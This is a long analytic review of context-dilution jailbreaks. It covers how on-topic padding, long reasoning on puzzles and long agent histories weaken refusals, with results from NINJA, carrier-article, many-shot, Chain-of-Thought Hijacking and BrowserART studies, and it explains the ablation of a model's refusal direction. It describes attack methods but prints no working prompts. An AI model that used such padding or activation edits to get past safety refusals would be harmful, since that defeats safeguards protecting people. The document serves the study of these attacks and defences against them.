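The developers do test for jailbreaks in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes two jailbreak tests. One uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt the attacker's budget allows. OpenAI ran both without the additional classifiers that protect the deployed model. It reports that Astra is much more robust than its predecessor,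 "including across longer trajectories". But a longer trajectory adds turns and requests as well as text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dilution. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of harmful requests in single messages and in conversations, and Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in the conversations.

The closest public evidence for these models is therefore the performance of older ones from the same companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had perfect scores on fully stated requests, but Gemini 3 Flash, which had a perfect score without padding, failed 45% of the time at 64,000 tokens. We can't tell from a new model's refusals on short prompts which of these it will resemble. The longest texts in that study would also fill only about a sixteenth of a million-token context window.

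## Which properties of the surrounding text matter?

In earlier experiments, the padding that helped the attacker most was on the same topic as the request, ran to thousands of tokens and came after the request. Few tests are designed to vary only one of these properties at a time, and their results sometimes conflict.

### Topic

Shah and colleagues usually padded the request with educational passages on the same subject. They also tried random HTML, the code behind web pages, which raised the attack success rate much less on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in this test. But the HTML differed from the passages in both topic and format, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

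Wang and colleagues kept the format the same and varied the topic. A language model wrote all their articles from keywords that were either related to the request or chosen at random. They tried about 25 prompts for each of four prohibited requests. The share of prompts that succeeded against GPT-4 was 56% with related articles and 30% with unrelated ones. For Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B and Gemini 1.5, the rates fell from between 21% and 61% to below 10%. GPT-3.5's rate also fell a long way from 93%, but the published results for unrelated articles are inconsistent. The reported average is 2%, while the results for the four requests average about 12%.

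Four requests are too few for a stable average. On GPT-4, an unrelated article lowered the success rate from 100% to 28% for one request and from 42% to 0% for another, but raised it from 5% to 44% for a third. Excluding that third request, the unrelated article lowered GPT-4's average from 73% to 25%. On Gemini 1.5, one request succeeded about a quarter of the time with either kind of article.

Besides on-topic padding, each carrier article opens with a short framing that makes the request look legitimate. Wang and colleagues repeated their main test of 100 goals, removing the framing in one run and the article in another.

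| Goals achieved out of 100 | Framing and article | Article only | Framing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 76 | 72 | 15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77 | 74 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

On GPT-4 and Llama-2, the two more resistant models, neither the framing nor the article worked well alone. The article, about 150 words of on-topic text, was a weak attack even with many attempts per goal. On GPT-3.5, the framing worked better without the article.

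Lu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on 400 cases from their benchmark, using four models from the GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 families. They gave each instruction alone, with random words, with a document about a different safety issue, and with its original document. All three kinds of padding were the same length. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects to each other, but all four models were least safe with the original document. Part of this difference may come from the unsafe material in the original documents, which Shah and colleagues tried to exclude from their padding.

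On the Llama models, however, the three kinds of padding differed only slightly. Shah and colleagues also used a Llama model when they found the large gap between on-topic prose and HTML. So the topic's influence must depend on something in the test other than the model family, such as the type of request or the format of the padding.

### When meaningless text is enough

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the results that seem hardest to reconcile with a topic effect. They filled up to 128,000 tokens with various kinds of text and always put the request last. They used 50 requests that models had refused without any padding. On Llama-3.1 models, "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin placeholder text, produced success rates at least as high as those of the harmful examples in a many-shot jailbreak. Harmless questions and answers also matched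 or beat the harmful examples on Llama models.

Kim and colleagues first compared three opening instructions, using harmful examples as the surrounding text. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the text approached its maximum length. With either of the two jailbreak instructions, they were also vulnerable at much shorter lengths. Every later experiment, including the one with placeholder text, used one of the jailbreak instructions. The placeholder results therefore show how much meaningless text adds to a jailbreak instruction, rather than its effect on a plain request.

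Harmful examples are also a weak baseline for these models. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers reported training it to resist many-shot jailbreaking. Before instruction tuning, the 8B model was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones. After tuning, harmful examples worked less well and harmless ones better. The success of harmless text may therefore partly reflect training against harmful examples.

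| Study | Padding compared | Place of the request | Other pressure to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | On-topic prose, random HTML | First | None | HTML much weaker |
| Wang and colleagues | On-topic and unrelated articles | Throughout the article | Framing that makes the request look legitimate | Unrelated articles usually much weaker |
| Lu and colleagues | Relevant documents, unrelated documents, random words | First and last | Instructions written to draw unsafe replies | Relevant documents least safe, the others similar |
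| Kim and colleagues | Harmful examples, harmless examples, prose, meaningless text | Last | A jailbreak instruction | On Llama, meaningless text at least as effective as harmful examples |

These findings are compatible if any padding weakens refusal a little and on-topic padding weakens it more. A slight weakening won't change the outcome when a model would firmly refuse the plain request, but it can when a jailbreak instruction has already brought the model close to complying. Kim and colleagues did not compare meaningless text with harmless prose on the same topic as each request, so their results don't rule out that on-topic padding works better.

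Fu and colleagues' control condition fits this account, since most models stayed safe when the harmless text came from unrelated books and there was no jailbreak instruction. This result doesn't depend on the easily recognised AdvBench requests. With 100 HarmBench requests stated in full, GPT-oss-20b's safety score fell from 98% without padding to 92% at 64,000 tokens, and GPT-oss-120b's fell from 97% to 91%.

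A direct test would give the same models the same requests surrounded by on-topic prose, unrelated prose or meaningless text of equal length, each with and without a jailbreak instruction. If this account is right, the topic should matter much more without the instruction than with it. If meaningless text works as well as on-topic prose without the instruction, the account is wrong and length matters more than Shah and colleagues' HTML result suggests.

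### Why topic might matter

Shah and colleagues suggest that relevant text draws a model's attention away from the request, while the model largely ignores irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues make a similar prediction from the softmax function. If on-topic words score higher because they resemble the request, fewer of them are needed to reduce the request's share of attention. Liu's finding that neutral filler barely affected retrieval is consistent with this. But neither Shah's team nor Wang's measured attention to on-topic and unrelated padding.

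Text can also weaken refusal while receiving little attention. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, added end-of-text markers to harmful requests. In the attention head they examined in Llama-2-7B, these markers received much less attention than an optimised suffix did. Yet the markers moved the model's internal representation of a harmful prompt towards those of harmless prompts, and the model could then answer the request. These markers are unusual tokens, and one head can't represent the whole model, but the result still means that low attention to HTML would not be enough to explain why HTML is a weak attack.

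On-topic prose could instead work through its meaning. A request surrounded by educational passages may look like part of a legitimate assignment, however much attention it gets. The framing contributed a lot on GPT-4 and Llama-2, which is some evidence for this. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need some padding that draws attention without making the request look legitimate, and some that makes the request look legitimate without drawing attention.

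### Length and replies about the padding

The two studies that designed context-dilution attacks found different effects of length. Wang and colleagues tested articles of 6 to 14 sentences on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their attack succeeded less than 30% of the time with articles shorter than eight sentences, about 50% near 12 sentences, and about 40% at 14. The success rate of Shah and colleagues' attack, NINJA, kept rising on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the context grew over thousands of tokens. Fourteen sentences is only a few hundred tokens, so carrier articles began to lose effectiveness at lengths where NINJA was just starting to improve.

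The failures explain the decline. Wang and colleagues report that short articles failed mostly because the model refused, while long ones failed mostly because the reply drifted to the article's subject. An attack has to avoid both outcomes, so its success rate is a product:

attack success rate = N × F

N is the non-refusal rate and F is the fraction of non-refused replies that fulfil the request, so the success rate is N × F. If longer padding raises N from 60% to 80% but lowers F from 90% to 60%, the success rate falls from 54% to 48%, even though the model refuses half as often. The success rate peaks at the length where the proportional gain in N from slightly more padding equals the proportional loss in F.

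Surrounding a harmful request with harmless text can stop a model from refusing without producing a reply that helps the attacker. Yu and colleagues call such replies "empty jailbreaks" and give a small example. When they put one or two harmless instructions around a prohibited request, Llama-2-7B still refused. With three, it stopped refusing, but its reply concentrated on the harmless material. In NINJA's larger-scale results on Mistral-7B, refusals likewise fell but success did not rise.

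The model probably loses track of the request at different lengths in the two attacks because they present it differently. NINJA presents the request as the task and the rest of the text as material for it, so the model has only one thing to do. A carrier article has the request between two of its sentences, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the article and the request is ambiguous. The framing helps to clarify it, and when they removed the framing, the most common failure was a reply that departed from the request. No one has tested NINJA's padding with the request left unmarked, which would show whether presentation accounts for the difference.

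Lu and colleagues tested how text length affects safety in 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words. They divided each document into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each paragraph was to the safety issue, and built shorter texts from the highest-rated ones. The Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe as the text grew to 500 words, but changed little after that.

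Lu and colleagues conclude that relevance probably matters more than length for the GPT-4o models. Their design only partly supports this, because the paragraphs they added to lengthen the text were less relevant than those already there. Safety could therefore have stayed flat because the added length made the models less safe while the lower average relevance made them safer. For the Llama models, the same design strengthens the case for a length effect, since safety kept falling even though the added text was less relevant.

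Kim and colleagues' curves are even less regular. With a jailbreak instruction and a series of example questions and answers, success peaked at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, then rose again near the maximum length. With continuous prose, the early peak usually came between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B became vulnerable only at 128,000 tokens. Longer text could therefore appear to help the attacker, hurt the attacker or make no difference, depending on which part of this range an experiment covers.

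They also filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The number of examples changed where the decline began, but success rose sharply near the maximum length in every case. Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor. Their experiment separates length from the number of examples, but not from dilution, which increases with length. Chen and colleagues separated length from dilution in tests of guardrails and found that dilution weakened the guardrails much more.

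### Position

Shah and colleagues also varied the position of the request within a text of 20,000 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, both the attack success rate and the non-refusal rate fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning to the end. Qwen2.5-7B was also most vulnerable when the request came first. When the request was between a quarter and half of the way through, however, Qwen refused least often but also fulfilled the fewest requests. It apparently missed many of them and wrote about the surrounding text instead.

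The wording that introduced the request changed with the request's position, because it had to refer to text above, below or on both sides. This may have affected how reliably the model treated the request as its task, especially when the request was in the middle.

Carrier articles showed almost no position effect on average, but this average conceals large differences between models.

| Success rate per prompt | First third of the article | Middle third | Final third |
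|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 81.3% | 72.2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 88.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 | 53.1% | 47.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 21.4% | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| Average | 47.9% | 44.5% | 47.1% |

Judging from the percentages, there appear to be about 30 prompts per cell, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. GPT-4's variation could therefore be chance. The differences on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna are too large to be chance. GPT-3.5 was most vulnerable when the request came early in the text, and Vicuna when it came late.

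These results show that not every model is most vulnerable when the request comes early. They don't refute the pattern on Llama-3.1, because moving a request through a carrier article changes its distance from the reply by a few hundred tokens at most, compared with almost 20,000 in NINJA.

### Does an early request get more attention or less?

Shah and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the position effect. In one passage, they suggest that an early request succeeds because the model gives it more attention and treats late instructions as less important. In another, they suggest that a model weights nearby tokens more heavily as it writes, so a distant request receives less scrutiny. They did not measure attention.

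Their own refusal rates count against the first explanation, that Llama treated late requests as unimportant. If it had, it should often have ignored the request and discussed the padding, which would have kept the non-refusal rate high while the success rate fell. Instead, both rates fell, which means Llama refused late requests more often rather than overlooking them.

The second explanation fits Llama better, since refusals became more common as the request moved closer to the reply. It doesn't fully account for Qwen, which refused least when the request was in the middle, even though a request at the beginning was farther from the reply. Qwen's results require a second effect, which is difficulty finding material in the middle of a long text. Models have this difficulty to different degrees, and Fu and colleagues found little sign of it when they varied the positions of their fragments.

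Dilution alone predicts no position effect, because the formula for the attention share has no term for position. Position matters only if it changes d, the request's lead over the padding. In the earlier 20,000-token example, if placing the request next to the reply raised d from 3 to 5, the request's share would rise from 2.0% to 12.9%.

Both explanations could be partly right if different attention heads do different jobs. Heads that identify the user's task might detect an early request reliably, while heads that help start a refusal might respond mainly to recent text. The model would then identify the request but fail to refuse it. Testing this would require measuring the two groups separately, because an average over all heads could hide the difference.

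The order of the text also limits what the padding can affect. In NINJA's most successful arrangement, the padding follows the request, so it can change only later internal states, including those where the reply begins, as *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. Any sign of harm in the model's representation of the request remains, so the failure must happen later, when the model uses that representation to produce a reply. When the request comes last, the padding can also alter the representation. The model may therefore fail to refuse early and late requests for different reasons.

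### Should the user's request go last?

Shah and colleagues recommend that interfaces for long documents place the user's request after the text. Their results on Llama and Qwen support this, and it probably has little downside for legitimate users. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random text to the tasks of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions. In both models for which they compared positions, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than after it.

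However, putting the request late is a weak defence. Vicuna answered every prompt that had the request in the final third of a carrier article. Kim and colleagues always put the request last, and their attacks still succeeded. Many-shot jailbreaking also works with the request at the end. None of these tests used NINJA's padding with a plain final request, but they show that a late position doesn't ensure a refusal.

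The advice also requires an interface that can separate the request from the document. The attacker writes both, and if they arrive as one message, moving that message to the end of the prompt doesn't change the order inside it, so the request can still come before thousands of words of padding. Separate fields for the document and the question would give the developer more control, but a document can also contain a request, as in the control condition that Gemini 3 Flash often failed in Fu and colleagues' study.

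## Does the same failure occur in long reasoning and in agents?

The attacker supplies the harmless text in a context-dilution jailbreak, but such text can also build up between a request and the reply without the attacker writing it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and later tokens attend to those steps as they do to the prompt. An agent accumulates a record of the pages it has opened, the tools it can use and the actions it has taken. Both cases can resemble NINJA's most successful arrangement, in which the request comes first and thousands of harmless tokens separate it from the reply. Models sometimes refuse less in both settings, but it is much less clear that the length of the text is the reason.

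### Reasoning as padding

In a pilot test for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful HarmBench instructions to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. The model complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. Each rate has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so chance can't explain the differences. However, the third condition changed the prompt as well as the length, and a prompt that urges a model to keep working may also make it more willing to finish the task. Cutting the reasoning short also removes its content, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

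Their attack gets a model to reason about a harmless puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before responding to the prohibited request. They tested it and three earlier attacks for reasoning models on a fixed set of 100 HarmBench items.

| Attack success rate | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
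| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded every time on four Chinese reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues told several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, about the weakness and gave them the prompts and logs. All of them acknowledged the report, and several began evaluating fixes, so later models may respond differently.

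These rates are far higher than NINJA's, but long reasoning is only one possible cause. The attack revises its prompts in response to the target's earlier replies, so it gets several attempts at each request, and these may account for much of its success rate, as with carrier articles. The puzzle also presents the prohibited request as part of an intellectual exercise, which could weaken refusal even if the model reasoned very little. The comparison with other attacks can't separate these causes because it doesn't include a puzzle prompt that leads to only brief reasoning.

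On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 36 of 50 HarmBench items (72%) at minimal reasoning effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These differences could easily be due to chance. If long reasoning were the main cause, success should have been much lower at minimal effort. Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting is not the same as the visible length of the reasoning, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify how closely the setting controls the length. Even so, the result suggests that the prompt accounted for much of the attack's success on this model. Zhao and colleagues tested dilution better when they measured activations and attention in an open model, because they kept the puzzle prompt the same and varied only the length of the reasoning.

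### Evidence that more reasoning helps

Many developers and researchers expect reasoning to make refusals more reliable, since the model has time to work out what a request means. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method based on this idea. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then adds the relevant safety rules to the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) and collects replies whose reasoning refers to those rules. Next, it removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text, so the model learns to recall the rules without having them in the prompt. Finally, a second model that is given the rules scores new replies, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

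OpenAI used this method to train o1. In OpenAI's tests, o1 balanced resisting jailbreaks with answering harmless requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. Both measures matter because a model can resist more jailbreaks simply by refusing more of everything. In one example, a user encoded a prohibited request and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, the model decoded the request and identified both the trick and the rule that applied. It then refused.

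The method may work less well when a smaller model learns from a larger one's reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that the smaller model can keep its earlier unsafe behaviours even after it learns the larger model's pattern of reasoning.

o1 differs from the models in OpenAI's comparison in many ways besides its reasoning. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, provide more direct evidence, because they varied the amount of reasoning within the same models. They tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 prohibited requests and scored the worst 10% of replies to each request. These scores improved almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

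They also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This is good evidence that more reasoning helps against attackers who adapt, although some attacks still succeeded at the highest level.

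Zaremba and colleagues also tested long prompts. One test used a many-shot attack to try to make o1-mini give wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero once the model reasoned enough. However, the prompt specified which section to ignore, so the task was much clearer than deciding whether to refuse. When they used many-shot prompts with prohibited requests reworded in the past tense, the attack succeeded up to 25% of the time, and extra reasoning did not appear to help the model resist. They attribute this to ambiguity about which replies broke the rules.

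*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that the benefit of reasoning fades when attackers can use images or the model's gradients (which show how to adjust an input to change the output). It argues that reasoning can still help in those cases. Context dilution needs neither images nor gradients, so this limit doesn't explain Zhao's results.

### What the model reasons about

The same experiments show a possible exception to the benefit of reasoning. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and describe the model as stuck in unproductive loops. Their automated attacker sometimes found prompts that distracted the model with other work, similar to the attack Zhao's team published nine months later. The link between very long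 reasoning and successful attacks is only a correlation. Some prompts may both take longer to reason about and be harder to refuse.

The subject of the reasoning could explain why it helps in one case and hurts in the other. In the earlier worked example, with a lead of d = 3, a 20-token request in a text of 20,000 tokens gets 2.0% of a head's attention. If the rest of the text is reasoning about a puzzle, it acts as padding. If the reasoning repeats the request while comparing it with safety rules, so that the same 20,000 tokens contain ten copies, the copies get 16.9% in total. The discussion of the rules could also support a refusal directly. This would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning effort made GPT-oss-120b much safer on fragmented requests. In that case, the model had to reconstruct the request in its reasoning, which put the harmful goal into the text in plain words.

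Reasoning may also influence refusal less than this explanation implies. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning to predict whether the model would refuse, with up to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies). When the researchers stopped the reasoning a fifth of the way through and generated eight answers from that point, the answers were usually consistent in refusing or complying.

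Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, reasoning made three models more likely to comply and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. These shifts affected harmful and harmless prompts alike, so no model got better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Forcing the models to reason for longer than they normally would made little difference.

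If the same is true of puzzle prompts, the prompt largely determines the outcome before the long reasoning begins. That would explain why the attack worked so well on GPT-5-mini at minimal effort, and "hijacking" the chain of thought would be partly the wrong name for it. The rise from 27% to 51% in the s1-32B pilot doesn't contradict this explanation, because up to 30% of prompts changed outcome in Ri's tests too. The further rise to 80% is harder to explain unless the length of the reasoning or the changed prompt also had an effect. An experiment could separate these two effects by giving a model one fixed puzzle prompt, stopping its reasoning at different lengths, and counting harmful answers. A second version could keep the length fixed and replace the puzzle-solving with reasoning about the request.

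### From chatbots to browser agents

Agents often attempt tasks that the same model would refuse in a chat. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a suite of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, most of them on imitation websites. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the tasks to avoid a refusal, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100, and an agent based on o1-preview attempted 63. An attempt counted whether or not it would have caused the intended harm.

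An agent's prompt is usually much longer than a chat message, but it differs in other ways as well. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, found a similar gap, with 0% compliance from a standalone model and 46.6% from a web agent. They identified three groups of causes:

- The agent software may paraphrase the user's goal, sometimes in milder terms, and place it in the system prompt, where refusal training rarely puts a harmful request.
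- The model chooses one action at a time from a fixed list, and each action may look harmless by itself.
- The agent keeps a record of pages and past actions, and may use it to revise its approach until it attempts something it first avoided.

Dilution could contribute to all three, since each adds text or separates the request from the next action. But the growing record is only one of several causes. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the imitation websites may also matter, because a model that recognises a test site may treat the task as harmless. The gap between chatbots and agents therefore can't be used to measure the effect of length.

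Shah and colleagues tested a GPT-4o browser agent on BrowserART with the harmful goal placed either before or after the list of actions, the page contents, the previous actions and a worked example. The attack succeeded more often when the goal came first, whether they gave the task directly or combined it with optimised suffixes, human rewording or a jailbreaking prefix. This agrees with their position test on Llama and Qwen. Agent software that puts the user's goal in the system prompt may therefore be at risk, since the page contents and previous actions then come after the goal.

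Both arrangements were the same length, so this test can't show whether an agent becomes less safe as its record grows. Shah and colleagues offer only a preliminary observation on that question, without figures. OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when they asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the task was part of a long series of exchanges.

### Refusals with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

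Hadeliya and colleagues varied length directly by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm, a benchmark in which agents carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool, so that difficulty wouldn't limit the agents. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

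| Model | Context window (tokens) | Change in refusals as padding grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens |

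We give a range for Grok because the paper is inconsistent about its final refusal rate, which is about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. By either figure, Grok's refusals fell while GPT-4.1-nano's rose, so long padding doesn't affect every agent in the same way.

Grok also did not become more useful to an attacker as it refused less often. Its performance on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and by 200,000 tokens it completed none of the harmless ones. NINJA had a similar effect on Mistral, which refused less often as it lost the ability to do the tasks. DeepSeek came closest to what an attacker would want. Its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat up to 50,000 tokens as its refusals dipped, and its performance on harmless tasks fell by only about 10 points at the longest padding.

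The extra refusals from GPT-4.1-nano may not mean it became safer either. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range. It refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its performance kept declining. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. For example, a model might reply that it can't do a task because it failed to understand it.

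GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by Wikipedia articles on the task's subject, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. On-topic text therefore gave the attacker no advantage over unrelated fiction, contrary to what NINJA's results would predict. But the scores reflect both whether the model complies and how well it does the task, so on-topic text could have reduced refusals slightly and still lowered the score by distracting the model.

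A single block of padding is also a poor imitation of an agent's history, which contains the agent's own steps towards the goal. Those steps could make the agent more likely to continue. The history may also contain code and tool output, which Hadeliya and colleagues did not test. They reached the models through outside services that may apply their own safety filters, so some refusals may have come from those filters.

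The timing of an agent's refusals matters as well as their frequency. A small share of the refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool, and this share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok. An agent that refuses at the last step may already have gathered information or changed something on a website, in which case counting the run as a refusal makes the agent look safer than it was.

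Long records can weaken a developer's safety instructions too. *Constitutional adapters* reports a test on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in which padding from old books separated a safety instruction in the system prompt from a later jailbreak. With little or no padding, the instruction protected the model well. The protection shrank as the padding grew, and eventually the model did worse with the instruction than without it at the same length. An agent's context often has this layout, with the developer's rules at the start and a growing record after them.

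## What changes inside the model when it stops refusing?

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model failed to detect a harmful request or detected it and answered anyway. In open models, researchers can look for the difference in the activations, the vectors that a model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Much of this research uses the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and controls whether the model refuses.

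### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. These are formatting tokens that follow the user's text, and the reply begins right after them. At each layer and token position, they averaged the activations for each set of instructions and took the difference:

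r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gave one candidate per layer and position. They chose the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

The refusal component is the size of an activation x along this direction. If r̂ is r rescaled to a length of 1, the refusal component is the dot product x · r̂. To remove the direction, they subtracted that part of the activation and left the rest:

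x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

In two dimensions, for example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), the refusal component of x is 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose refusal component is zero. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves almost all of the others intact.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it at a single layer instead, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both tests are needed because harmful and harmless instructions also differ in topic and vocabulary, so many directions could separate them without affecting refusal.

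The direction doesn't seem to account for every refusal, however. Arditi and colleagues also made the change permanent and measured attack success on HarmBench. Attacks on the altered Llama-2-7B succeeded 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without and 79.2% with). Llama-2's system prompt contains safety guidelines, but a further analysis suggested that the prompt's wording didn't fully explain the result. Llama-2 can apparently withhold a harmful answer without relying on this direction.

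Zhao and colleagues repeated the two-way test on Qwen3-14B, an open model that reasons before it answers, using a direction from layer 25 of 40. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore also controls refusal in a reasoning model, at least when the prompt is short.

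### The refusal component as reasoning grows

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of long harmless reasoning on the refusal component. They put the same puzzle before three kinds of request: harmless ones, harmful ones, and harmful ones wrapped in a well-known role-play jailbreak. Qwen3-14B wrote up to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle. The researchers then cut tokens from the middle to make versions as short as 1,000 tokens, and measured the refusal component at the last token of each.

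The component stayed near zero up to about layer 15 for all requests. In later layers it was clearly positive for harmful requests, but it shrank as the reasoning got longer, most of all in the last layers. The role-play version showed the same decline. For harmless requests, the component hardly changed with length. Zhao and colleagues found a similar but weaker decline in GPT-OSS-20B, where they had only enough memory to test 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

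Because the request came before the reasoning, the decline must arise in what later tokens receive from the request or in how later layers process it. Suppose an attention head gives the harmful span a share A of its weight. If the values in the span have an average refusal component v, and those in the rest of the text have an average of u, the head adds

A·v + (1 − A)·u

to the refusal component of the last token. In the earlier example of a 20-token request, u was zero, so with v = 1 the contribution falls from 0.69 to 0.02. If the harmless text carries a slightly negative component, such as u = −0.2, the contribution falls from 0.63 to −0.18. In that case the padding also pushes against refusal, besides taking weight from the request.

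Zhao and colleagues describe harmful tokens as strengthening the refusal direction and harmless tokens as weakening it, so they seem to have both effects in mind. A negative u is plausible because, in a separate test without reasoning, they found that harmless instructions had a positive refusal component in the middle layers but a negative one in the final layers. The steady result for harmless requests fits either version of the formula, because v and u are about equal for those requests and the sum barely depends on A.

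Zhao and colleagues measured the component at the last token of the puzzle reasoning, before the model turns to the request, so a low component there doesn't mean that the model was about to comply. The component could rise again if the model restated the request while deciding how to respond. They also compared successful and failed attacks, but they measured those activations at the end of the complete reply, so any difference could be a result of what the model wrote rather than its cause.

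A model can still refuse after its refusal component falls. GPT-OSS-20B's component fell over just 8,000 tokens of puzzle reasoning, yet in Fu and colleagues' tests, the same model was 99% safe on fully stated AdvBench requests in 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from books. The book text may lower the component less than puzzle reasoning does, or the component may have fallen there too but stayed above the level that triggers a refusal. Measuring the component on Fu and colleagues' prompts would show which explanation is right.

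### Where the attention goes

Zhao and colleagues next measured attention in Qwen3-14B as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. For each head, they divided the attention on the harmful request by the attention on the puzzle text in the prompt. The average ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158. The decline was clearest in layers 15 to 35, where the refusal component also appears, and layers 28 and 30 showed some of the largest differences.

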